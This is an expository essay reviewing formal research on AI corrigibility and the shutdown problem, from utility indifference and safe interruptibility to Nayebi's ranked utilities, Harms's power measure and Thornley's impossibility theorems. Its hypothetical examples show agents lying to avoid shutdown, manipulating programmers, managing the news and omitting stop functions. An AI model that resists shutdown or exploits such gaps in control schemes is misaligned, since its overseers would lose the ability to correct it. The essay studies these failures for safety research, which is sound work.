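- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

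"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) aims for an agent that never has an incentive to resist shutdown, not just one that has the incentive but cannot act on it. The paper therefore rejects the obvious fix of penalizing deception, because an agent that gains by misleading people would look for ways to influence them that fall outside the penalty's definition of "deception".

For the mathematics they narrowed the idea to the *shutdown problem*. The programmers have a button. They also have two utility functions: U_N, a possibly mistaken first attempt at describing the agent's normal task, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine these into a single utility function U that meets five desiderata:

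- U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
- U gives it no incentive to prevent them from pressing the button.
- U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
- U gives it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

This list omits parts of the informal idea, such as repairing a broken button or being honest about anything else. Soares and colleagues also assume that programmers have U_S, an assumption they call "unrealistic". For example, if an agent has started constructing a building, it isn't obvious what shutting down would mean. Halting the cranes at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the structure apart safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

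### Armstrong's construction

The idea of indifference goes back at least to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes an AI system sitting on explosives while a person holds the detonator, ready to fire if the system turns against humanity. A system with the goal of surviving would first take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person. A system indifferent to whether the explosives went off would leave them alone, since seizing them would only complicate its plans. The proposal was attractive because designers could produce this indifference without understanding the system's other goals.

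Let u be the system's original utility function and X a chance event with two results, 1 and 0. Armstrong groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Call one such group E, and split it into E₁, where X = 1, and E₀, where X = 0. Write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the average utility in each part, weighted by probability. The new utility function v leaves every world unchanged except those in E₁, where

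v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Suppose that X = 1 sets off the explosives and that, for some history, the average utility is 5 if they go off and 50 if they don't. Every world in which they go off then gets an extra 45 utility. Both averages are now 50, and the ranking of worlds within each group doesn't change.

Armstrong proves that the probability p that X = 1 does not affect the decisions an agent maximizing v makes before X. Until X happens, the agent cannot observe any difference between worlds with the same history, so each observation rules out either all of a group of such worlds or none of it. In each remaining group, the average of v is the same over the worlds where X = 1 as over those where X = 0, so shifting probability between them does not change the expected value of v.

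X can be any chance event in this definition, even a future share price, but Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant whatever the agent does. A quantum measurement also keeps U(E₀) defined. If the agent learned in advance that X = 0 was impossible, computing U(E₀) would mean dividing zero by zero. One of his lemmas, which lets the agent apply the correction to several histories at once, explicitly assumes that X is independent of everything before it.

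A shutdown button cannot be independent in this way, since its purpose is to let people respond to what the agent has done. Whether they press it depends on what they believe and want, and an agent may be able to influence both. In the explosives story, a designer could keep the person's decision separate from X by letting the person start a quantum measurement whose outcome will, with very high probability, fire the charge. The 2015 model has no such intermediate step, and the press itself takes the place of X.

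### The three-step model

In that model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button (the observation o), and then takes an action a₂. The obvious way to combine the utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues' Theorems 1 and 2 show that this fails if the reward for shutting down is too low or too high.

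Suppose normal work is worth 100 and the programmers are equally likely to press the shutdown button or not. The agent can tell a lie that cuts the chance of a press to 10% but lowers the value of its work by 2. If shutting down is worth 60, honesty has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, while lying has 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2, so the agent lies. If shutting down is worth 150, the agent gains by giving up the same 2 units to alarm the programmers into pressing. At 100, neither manipulation raises its expected utility. But a fixed value for shutting down won't stay right for long, because events such as winning the lottery can greatly increase what the agent could achieve by staying on.

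The solution is a correction that depends on what the agent has done:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses,
U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody presses,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. After any action a₁, the expected value of U is therefore E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not anyone presses the button, and three theorems follow.

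According to Theorem 3, an agent that sees the button pressed acts exactly like one maximizing U_S. By then f(a₁) is a constant and doesn't affect the choice, so the agent shuts down.

Theorem 4 compares two possible first actions. The agent prefers the one with the higher E[U_N | no press; a₁], because its expected utility reduces to that quantity, which doesn't depend on the probability of a press or on U_S.

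Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Until the agent makes its observation, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. If nobody presses it, the agent continues to maximize U_N.

### What the theorems count as manipulation

Whether these results show that the agent won't manipulate its programmers depends on what counts as manipulation. In proving that the obvious combination fails, Soares and colleagues considered a "manipulative action" that is worth less than some default action according to U_N and makes a press less likely. (They also considered the mirror image, which makes a press more likely.) With the correction term, the agent avoids every action of this form.

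They say that the form is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into making a new subsystem corrigible, and the programmers might be less inclined to press the button once they saw this. That action fits the form, but nobody would call it manipulative. The form also leaves out any manipulation that takes no extra effort. If an honest progress report takes ten minutes to write and a misleading one takes five, the misleading report scores higher on U_N. By Theorem 4 the agent sends it and deceives the programmers, though not to protect itself from the button.

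The narrow form is adequate for Theorems 1 and 2, because one clear example is enough to show that a utility function rewards manipulation, and it can be the one with the easiest algebra. A guarantee that an agent will not manipulate anyone has to cover every kind of manipulation, so a proof that uses the same narrow form establishes much less. Soares and colleagues warn that their result may seem to satisfy the desiderata about not preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button, and then give a counterexample showing that it does not.

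### The coin and the arm

Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin or build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. By Theorem 5, the agent evaluates both actions as though nobody will press the button.

If the agent only watches, an unpressed button carries no information about the coin, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is 1 × 10 = 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

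The arm does not affect the coin. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction term then gives the agent the utility it would have expected if there had been no press. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent receives the equivalent of a win either way.

Before giving this example, Soares and colleagues wrote that the agent will not give up any U_N, however little, to alter the probability of a press. But suppose building the arm lowers its value by 1 unit, to 9. That is still more than 5, so the agent gives up a unit to make a press more likely. Theorem 4 remains true because of its definition of loss. When Soares and colleagues extended their model from two observations to many, they redefined the value of an action as its expected U_N *given that nobody presses*. By this measure, the arm is a gain of 4. The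 condition made no difference in the simpler model because the button could stay unpressed in only one way.

An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events go badly, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases. It would also have a reason to remove anything that causes the button to be pressed after good news, including the programmers' own tendency to press it then. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they indicate as well as what they cause. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

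*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, finds the same flaw in a simpler proposal, in which the agent treats the probability of a button press as fixed at, say, 25%. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and value the ticket as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

### Machinery that ignores the button

A better way of reasoning about what would have happened if no one had pressed the shutdown button might fix the coin problem. Soares and colleagues thought the other failure was harder to fix. They imagined an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and can choose whether the machines will stop when someone presses the button.

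Suppose that adding the stop function takes a little time, so U_N is 99.9 with it and 100 without it. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they keep running. The agent's calculation is:

| | With stop function | Without stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| Expected U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99.9 | 1,100 |
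| Expected U if somebody presses | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function. The worse the consequences of pressing the shutdown button, the larger the compensation, so U_S has no influence on the choice. More generally, if one action is better than another by any amount ε > 0 according to U_N, the agent takes it, however much worse it is according to U_S (Theorem 6). For the same reason, it wouldn't use any resources to repair an unreliable shutdown button.

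The correction term is only part of the problem. Any agent that behaves *exactly* like a U_N-maximizer before a press will leave out the stop function, because a U_N-maximizer would. On a strict reading, the requirement that the agent otherwise maximize U_N therefore conflicts with the requirement that it build only systems that obey shutdown commands. The programmers also can't ask it to preserve shutdown "at all costs", since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

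Arbital, following an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. If an agent keeps recalculating the correction, its present self will disapprove of the corrections its future selves use. If the utility function instead includes those future corrections, any damage to the agent's performance after a press of the shutdown button earns it a larger bonus. A self-modifying agent of this second type has no reason to keep its shutdown code. Soares and colleagues report that the variant in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) avoids this failure but makes the agent act as though it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

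### Whether this was drift

Indifference clearly differs from corrigibility in important cases, but there is little sign that anyone passed over a more faithful definition to get a theorem. In 2010 Armstrong wanted a method that didn't require anyone to understand the AI system's goals, and he warned that keeping a self-improving system indifferent would take great care. In 2015 he and his co-authors had no better definition to reject. They presented the model as a toy, proved Theorem 6 against their own proposal, and called the problem "wide open". They also expected the eventual framework for corrigibility to look nothing like theirs, so it would be unfair to cite this paper as a case of researchers fooling themselves with a convenient definition.

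Giving the narrower property the broader one's name can mislead readers. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016), a forum post with a table comparing several learning agents, defined "corrigibility" as wanting neither to avoid nor to trigger changes to one's values. That definition does not require building obedient subsystems, repairing the button or being honest, so the agent on the building site could satisfy it. It was a working label in a short post, but anyone who read the table with the 2015 meaning in mind would read far more into it than it showed.

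A comment under Arbital's article makes a deeper objection, that utility indifference treats some symptoms of lacking intellectual humility without trying to model the humility itself. The commenter understood the motive for studying corrigibility to be a kind of humility in which the agent recognizes that it may be wrong. The 2015 paper similarly admits that nobody was close to formalizing an agent that understands it might be flawed.

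### Later indifference methods

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) distinguished three goals that earlier work had conflated. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without motivating the agent to influence that event. The second is to make the agent act as though some event could never happen. The third is to make the agent switch from one reward function to another without planning for the switch.

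They also named the property that made Armstrong's quantum measurement convenient. An event is *unriggable* if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A reward can safely depend on such an event, but problems arise quickly when it depends on one the agent can influence.

Their example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half of the people arriving are adults and the rest are teenagers, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. A human checks 1% of arrivals, and the robot loses a point if the check exposes a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It earns about 0.5 points per person if it judges by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband and serves the teenagers too.

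One of their remedies makes the reward depend instead on whether the person would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't influence that, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, and it serves only people it believes to be adults. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method is no use if humans are supposed to control the agent through the actual event. Applied to shutdown, it would make the agent respond to whether its programmers would have pressed the button in some hypothetical situation, rather than to whether they did. The hypothetical event is much easier to prove things about because the agent can't affect it, but the programmers' control depended on the actual press.

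In a related design, the agent compares a successful press with one that has no effect because of a rare malfunction. *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's own catalogue of these proposals, explains that the relevant comparison is with people who *chose* not to press, since people who tried to press and failed may behave very differently.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a corrective reward like f when switching an agent between reward functions. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old reward until the switch and for the new one afterwards. They add that the arrangement is unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. Giving one term slightly less than full weight makes the corrective reward more stable. They hope for research that goes beyond indifference to corrigibility, where the agent actively helps people improve its goals.

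### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 conference paper, Orseau and Armstrong address a different problem. They assume the reward function is correct and ask how people can interrupt an agent while it is still learning without teaching it the wrong lesson. They describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going out brings less reward than staying in to sort.

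"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary policy that people impose on the agent, not as part of its environment. Roughly, a policy is *safely interruptible* if the agent's choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, whatever the rule for interrupting and whatever the agent must do during an interruption.

A small MDP shows how an agent can learn to avoid human control. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. It can also move to a better state and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but there people may interrupt it and force it into an action that earns nothing. If they do so at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the safe state, where nobody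 ever interrupts it, because that is optimal for the rewards it actually receives.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so being forced to take a bad action in some state doesn't lower the estimated value of that state. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the agent took next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

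The proof requires the agent to sometimes ignore the stop button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, although nobody would ask for this in a stop button. The reason is that learning algorithms converge only if they keep trying every action in every state, and reliable interruptions could prevent that. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the chance of obeying an interruption at step t is 1 − c/log t, for a constant c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, although a designer can choose a much smaller c. This requirement is a structural axiom, which the paper states openly.

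Arbital complains that journalists reported the paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, which the paper does not claim to be. A Q-learning agent is easy to interrupt because it cannot represent the possibility that someone will interrupt it. An agent that understood its situation could represent that possibility. An even larger difference from corrigibility is that the paper assumes the reward function is correct, whereas corrigibility matters most when the programmers have got the goals wrong.

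### What indifference leaves out

Carey and Everitt (2023) grant in *Human Control* that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction it receives. But they point out that an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve equipment that only matters during shutdown, to make sure that people give the right instruction, or to avoid building subsystems that won't obey.

Carey and Everitt also prove that utility indifference leads to a precisely defined form of safe, obedient behaviour if four further conditions hold. First, if the agent pursues its normal task as though no shutdown were coming, the human remains *vigilant*, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her. Second, obedience remains possible whatever the agent did earlier. Third, both instructions always have some chance of being given. Fourth, shutting down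 never harms the human on average. The first two conditions assume that most of the problem is already solved, since the manipulated programmer violates the first and the machinery without a stop function violates the second.

In their counterexample, the human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and manipulation can stop her from asking for it when she wants it. The indifferent agent has no incentive to influence whether she presses the button, but it manipulates her anyway because doing so raises its reward for its normal task. It then obeys whatever instruction it gets. Her expected utility is −1/4, so she would have been better off shutting the agent down at the start.

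A variant called causal indifference does better on subsystems. The agent ignores any effect its actions have on which instruction it will receive, but it prepares for both, so it has a reason to keep shutdown working. It still manipulates the human in this example, because nothing in its objective rewards keeping her well informed.

### A rediscovery in 2025

In autumn 2025, the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprinted MIRI's recent account of this research from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The account describes the search for an agent that lets people switch it from one utility function to another with a button, keeps the button working, and installs the same button on any robots it builds. According to MIRI, workshops with mathematicians produced no really good ideas.

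One reader found what seemed to be a solution to the problem within a few seconds, and could find no fault with it after a few more minutes. He later learned that it was very close to utility indifference, with a known change that prevents the agent from managing the news. In his version, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10.

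The device calculates the adjustment when Alice presses, using the traffic conditions at that moment, so Bob can't profit by arranging for a press after bad luck, as the agent with the coin could. But the reader also noted that Bob would refuse to add even one second to his walk to take a route that passed near both places. He offered this to illustrate how far Bob's indifference goes, and it is also an example of Theorem 6, since Bob won't give up anything to be ready for Alice's instruction.

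The reader claimed only to have solved the "narrow problem" of switching goals without giving the agent a reason to control the switch, and that claim is plausible. MIRI also wanted the agent to maintain the button and pass it on to its successors. A careful person could easily think the question was settled, because indifference is simple to state and verify, and the requirements it fails to meet don't appear in the formula.

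Other readers in the same discussion objected to the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. They argued that humans, companies and language models don't fit that description, so we may learn little about other kinds of agent from failures in the 2015 model. Defenders replied that expected utility theory is still the best available theory of rational choice. Soares and colleagues had suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, but did not know what could replace it. One reader proposed agents that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Such an agent would still need a rule for choosing between unranked outcomes, and only some rules would let people shut it down.

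## Later definitions of corrigibility that come with proofs

An indifferent agent won't give up any of its normal task to stay correctable, which is why the agent on the building site left out the stop function. An obvious remedy is to rank obedience above the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this with five utility functions and proves theorems about an agent that maximizes their weighted sum. In the version for an AAAI workshop in January 2026, Nayebi calls the result "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". That claim to be first depends on the word "complete" and on the choice of game. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already designed a safety layer that makes utility-maximizing agents accept changes to their goals, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile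 universes".

### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In Nayebi's version, an assistant is considering a task, and neither it nor the human can see the full state of the world. The assistant may send the human a message. It then chooses whether to disable the switch and do the task, wait for approval, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human replies ON to let the task go ahead or OFF to shut the assistant down.

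The five utilities, from most to least important, are:

- U₁, deference: +1 if the assistant waits, −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself off.
- U₂, switch access: zero if the assistant leaves the probability that the switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if every sentence in its messages is true, −1 if any is false.
- U₄, caution: a penalty between 0 and −1 for changing a set of auxiliary quantities, such as whether the power supply still works. Nayebi adapted it from an impact measure called attainable utility preservation.
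- U₅, usefulness: the human's utility from the task or from shutdown, which lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights are positive and in descending order, and three inequalities keep them far enough apart:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅,

where |c| is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. According to Theorem 1, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and incurs no impact penalty. Within those limits, it maximizes U₅.

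### What Theorem 1 takes from its definitions

The proof that the assistant waits compares the worst score it can get by waiting with the best score it can get by not waiting. Suppose B = 1, |c| = ½ and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, which satisfy all three inequalities. An assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and produces the worst possible outcome for the human. An assistant that doesn't wait scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so the assistant waits.

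Replacing "deference" with its definition turns the first part of the theorem into "an assistant whose largest reward is for waiting will wait". The inequalities add only that the other rewards are too small to outweigh this one. The rules of the game then guarantee shutdown, because an assistant that has waited has no further move after the human replies OFF. In the 2015 model by Soares and colleagues, the agent could still act after the shutdown button was pressed, so they had to prove that it would choose to shut down.

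Waiting for approval is also a different property from accepting shutdown. In the game with many rounds, Nayebi counts every unapproved action as a failure. A robot mower that starts without asking but stops as soon as anyone tells it to would fail in every round, though most people would say it accepts shutdown.

U₂ plays no part in the proof, and its weight doesn't appear in the inequalities. In the 2025 preprint, Nayebi defined the shutdown states to include every state that results when the assistant waits and the human replies OFF. He then defined a switch as working if waiting and an OFF reply lead to a shutdown state. Every switch works by this definition, including one with its wires cut, so U₂ is zero whatever the assistant does. The workshop version fixes this by recording in each state whether the assistant is on or off. The proof of Theorem 1 is valid even with the faulty definition,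 because it assumes that waiting never disables the switch.

To define truthfulness, Nayebi assumes that each message comes with a truth set, a list of the situations in which it is true, and U₃ checks whether the actual situation is on the list. Someone has to supply these lists, which is hard for ordinary language. True sentences can also mislead. A purchasing assistant might truthfully tell its owner that a supplier is the cheapest and leave out that it always delivers late. In the last step of the proof, the assistant chooses whichever permitted message leads to the highest expected U₅, given how the human will respond. If the developers got U₅ wrong, the assistant will look for true statements that win approval for the wrong task. Nayebi replies that U₄ blocks truthful but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. This doesn't help the owner in the example, who has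 been misled even though the order can be cancelled later.

The proof also assumes that some truthful message always brings the impact penalty to zero. That may be false if the task itself changes one of the auxiliary quantities. The assistant might then do best by choosing a true message that makes the human refuse, because any impact penalty outweighs everything the assistant could gain from U₅.

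Nayebi gives a counterexample to the claim that corrigibility alone makes an assistant beneficial. Suppose the task is worth −2 to the human, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, gets approval and does the harmful task. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt: the human is vigilant, and immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. A vigilant human takes into account how the assistant chooses its messages when she judges the task, so the assistant can't mislead her with selective truths. The vigilance assumption therefore rules out much of what a definition of manipulation would otherwise have to cover.

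### The case for Nayebi's framework

A theorem that follows closely from its definitions can still be useful in a specification, since engineers want the required behaviour to follow from the design with as little argument as possible. Nayebi objects that current training methods combine obedience, honesty and helpfulness into a single learned score, with no guarantee of which will take priority when they conflict. Keeping the five utilities separate and ranked means that no gain on the task can outweigh disabling the switch, which is an advance on utility indifference. The assistant also waits however little the human knows and however badly she chooses, whereas Garber and colleagues had found that giving the human more information can make an ordinary utility-maximizing assistant less inclined to wait.

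Nayebi also proves what happens if the assistant learns the utilities imperfectly. Let ε be the planning error plus four times the error in the learned total. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or incurs an impact penalty is then at most

ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the three margins Δ measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the inequalities. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and ½, so the sum in brackets is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, then ε = 0.05 and the probability of failure is at most 16%.

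This bound requires more accuracy than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, an average, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories. A learned measure of truthfulness could be excellent on average but badly wrong about a few unusual sentences, and an assistant that maximizes the learned score has an incentive to find those sentences.

The guarantees for many rounds are much weaker. A choice made now can affect every later reward, so each margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the proof's upper limit on the absolute value of one round's total reward. Nayebi calculates that this requires γ to be below 1/3 at best, and suggests clipping the rewards otherwise, but does not work through the proof for clipped rewards. The true limit is lower. The third margin is less than α₄.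 The weights are in descending order and the first inequality makes α₁ more than 1.5α₄, so M is more than 4.5α₄. The condition therefore requires 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 0.1, which means that the assistant values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now.

Another part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents with a meter running from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits none of the listed failures, the probability that the meter ever passes λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, this bound is about 99.6%, so it rules out almost nothing.

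The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is empty if there is any error at all. It requires the human's expected utility in the worst safe case to be at least B. But B is the most she can ever get, so the two would have to be equal, and the formula then allows an error of exactly zero. This doesn't show that the assistant would be harmful, only that the theorem doesn't establish the benefit that the abstract announces. (The formula for a single round does tolerate some error.)

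Nayebi defines the action that creates new agents so that they inherit the five utilities, which ensures that they are corrigible. But the 2015 requirement was about an agent that could choose what to build. For agents that an attacker has modified, Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether they will ever violate corrigibility, although one can check whether they do so within a limited number of steps.

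Nayebi's description of the framework became more modest in one respect. In the preprint, Nayebi called it "implementable" and suggested how to measure each utility in current language models. In the workshop version, Nayebi writes that it is not a turn-key solution for those models and offers it as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate. The later description is fair, because the framework shows how to put safety first once somebody can measure truthfulness, impact and access to the switch.

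### Harms's formula and its failure

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thought it was a mistake to assemble corrigibility from separate parts. In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the overview of a series of essays, he argued that obedience, caution and openness to modification all come from one simple property. Roughly, a corrigible agent works to keep its *principal*, the person it serves, in control and able to fix the agent's mistakes. Harms then tried to measure how much power a person has.

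His formula compares what happens when a person acts on one set of values with what happens when she acts on another. Suppose that her actions fully reveal the values behind them, and that the AI system is strong enough to bring about any outcome it likes. The formula then simplifies to

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ].

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and f(v′, v) is the outcome the system produces when the person's real values are v′ but her actions express v. Both terms measure how good the outcome is according to v. If the system responds to what she does, acting on v should produce a better outcome by that measure than acting on v′, and the difference is her power.

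Harms tried the idea on an example in which servants bring food to a queen, Alice. She likes pizza best and orders her favourite food 90% of the time. Each food is worth between −100 and 100 to her. Her power is about 31 if the servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and about 57 if they always do. If they instead read her face and bring her favourite food whatever she orders, her power is 0. This seems right, because she gets what she wants but her orders make no difference.

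An AI system that chooses its behaviour to maximize the formula can score higher by making the outcome terrible for a person whose actions match her values, f(v′, v′). If the two draws are the same (v = v′), both terms become v(f(v, v)) and the difference is zero, however good or bad the outcome is. If they differ, f(v′, v′) appears only in the second term, with a minus sign, so making that outcome worse raises the score.

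Suppose a person is equally likely to be a pizza lover or a salad lover. A pizza lover values pizza at 10, salad at 0 and a ruined world at −100, and a salad lover swaps the values of pizza and salad. An obedient system always provides what the person requests through her actions. A destructive system does so only when her actions don't match her values, and otherwise ruins the world.

| Values drawn (v, v′) | Obedient system | Destructive system |
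|---|---|---|
| Pizza, pizza | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Salad, salad | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Pizza, salad | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Salad, pizza | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Average | 5 | 55 |

The destructive system scores eleven times as high, but it would ruin the world almost every time, because real people mostly ask for what they want.

Harms reasoned that the system couldn't do much harm through the subtracted second term, because there it has access only to v′, not to the v used to evaluate the result. But the system can lower that term without access to v, by producing an outcome that is terrible by almost every set of values. Harms had noted in 2024 that the second term might reward making things worse, and that this needed more thought.

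In the 2024 overview, Harms warned that the measure "almost certainly" didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility, but claimed that it solved the toy shutdown problem better than anything he had seen elsewhere. He found the flaw about seventeen months later, when another forum user asked him to work through a toy problem. No other researcher who read his work seems to have noticed it, though he thought few people had checked the mathematics closely. In November 2025 he published a retraction and added warnings to the original essays, including a note in the overview that the formalism had "failed catastrophically".

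Harms considered dropping the second term. But when a person's request is ambiguous, the system would then tend to act on whatever values are most typical, and it might gather power until the ambiguity was resolved. Another repair kept the minus sign but made the formula more complicated. Harms preferred to abandon the formula and keep it only as a warning, though he still thinks corrigibility is a good target.

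This looks more like an oversight than drift. Harms had no theorem to protect, and he added the second term so that a score of zero would mean having no power, which is reasonable. The problem didn't show up in the Alice example because her servants weren't trying to maximize the formula.

The flaw in the power formula also drew attention away from a gap Harms had acknowledged from the start. His full measure of corrigibility multiplies the increase in the principal's power by the similarity between her values and the values she would have if the system did nothing. He meant the similarity term to penalize manipulation, but admitted that it would also discourage the system from teaching her the history of philosophy. A reader added that it would stop the system from protecting her against manipulation by others. Harms agreed, and had no better definition of manipulation.

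### Thornley's negative results

In *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. He wants something narrower than corrigibility, an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone does, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

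In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. Suppose a press has a 50% chance if the agent leaves the button alone and a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent one. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The proof needs six conditions. One is that preferences are transitive, and another, Better Chances, is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y. A third is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what follows.

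This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why such agents are rare if their preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or are exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer in a life of a given length. Its life can be short or long, depending on when someone presses the button, and it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either.

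Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. It must then prefer a long life with 3 facts to the short life with 3, because one extra fact breaks the tie. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference about shutdown in at least 30.

In the Third Theorem, Thornley shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with the button, so the sacrifice may not deter it. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which he regards as a low standard of usefulness, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow morning or spends tomorrow discovering nothing and then shuts down. It would rather spend today preventing tomorrow's shutdown, and find 101 facts tomorrow, than find 50 today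 and be shut down. An agent with the discount factor that Nayebi's theorem for many rounds requires would value 101 facts tomorrow at less than 10.1 facts today, so it would take the 50. That much impatience makes the agent less likely to resist shutdown, but also much less useful.

### What the impossibility depends on

A negative theorem depends on its definitions as much as a positive one does. A proof that an agent is corrigible is misleading if its definition of corrigibility is too weak, and Thornley's negative results would mislead if his conditions were stronger than an agent needs to meet in order to be useful. He is careful to write only that the theorems "suggest" a difficulty. He also uses them to guide the search for agents that reliably leave the button alone, since any such agent must violate at least one of his conditions.

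This explains how Nayebi's positive theorem and Thornley's negative ones can both be true. Nayebi's assistant cares directly about whether it waits and whether it preserves the switch, so it violates the condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself. Thornley had already considered this approach and doubted that developers could rely on it. They can punish an agent in training for blocking the button, but a capable agent could also mislead people, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Nobody knows how to confirm that it has learned an aversion to tampering in general and not just to the tricks it was punished for. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Nayebi assumes that the aversion is strong enough through his choice of weights, and that it is general enough through his definitions of the utilities.

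Armstrong's indifference methods violate another condition, that the preference between two options doesn't depend on which others are available. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

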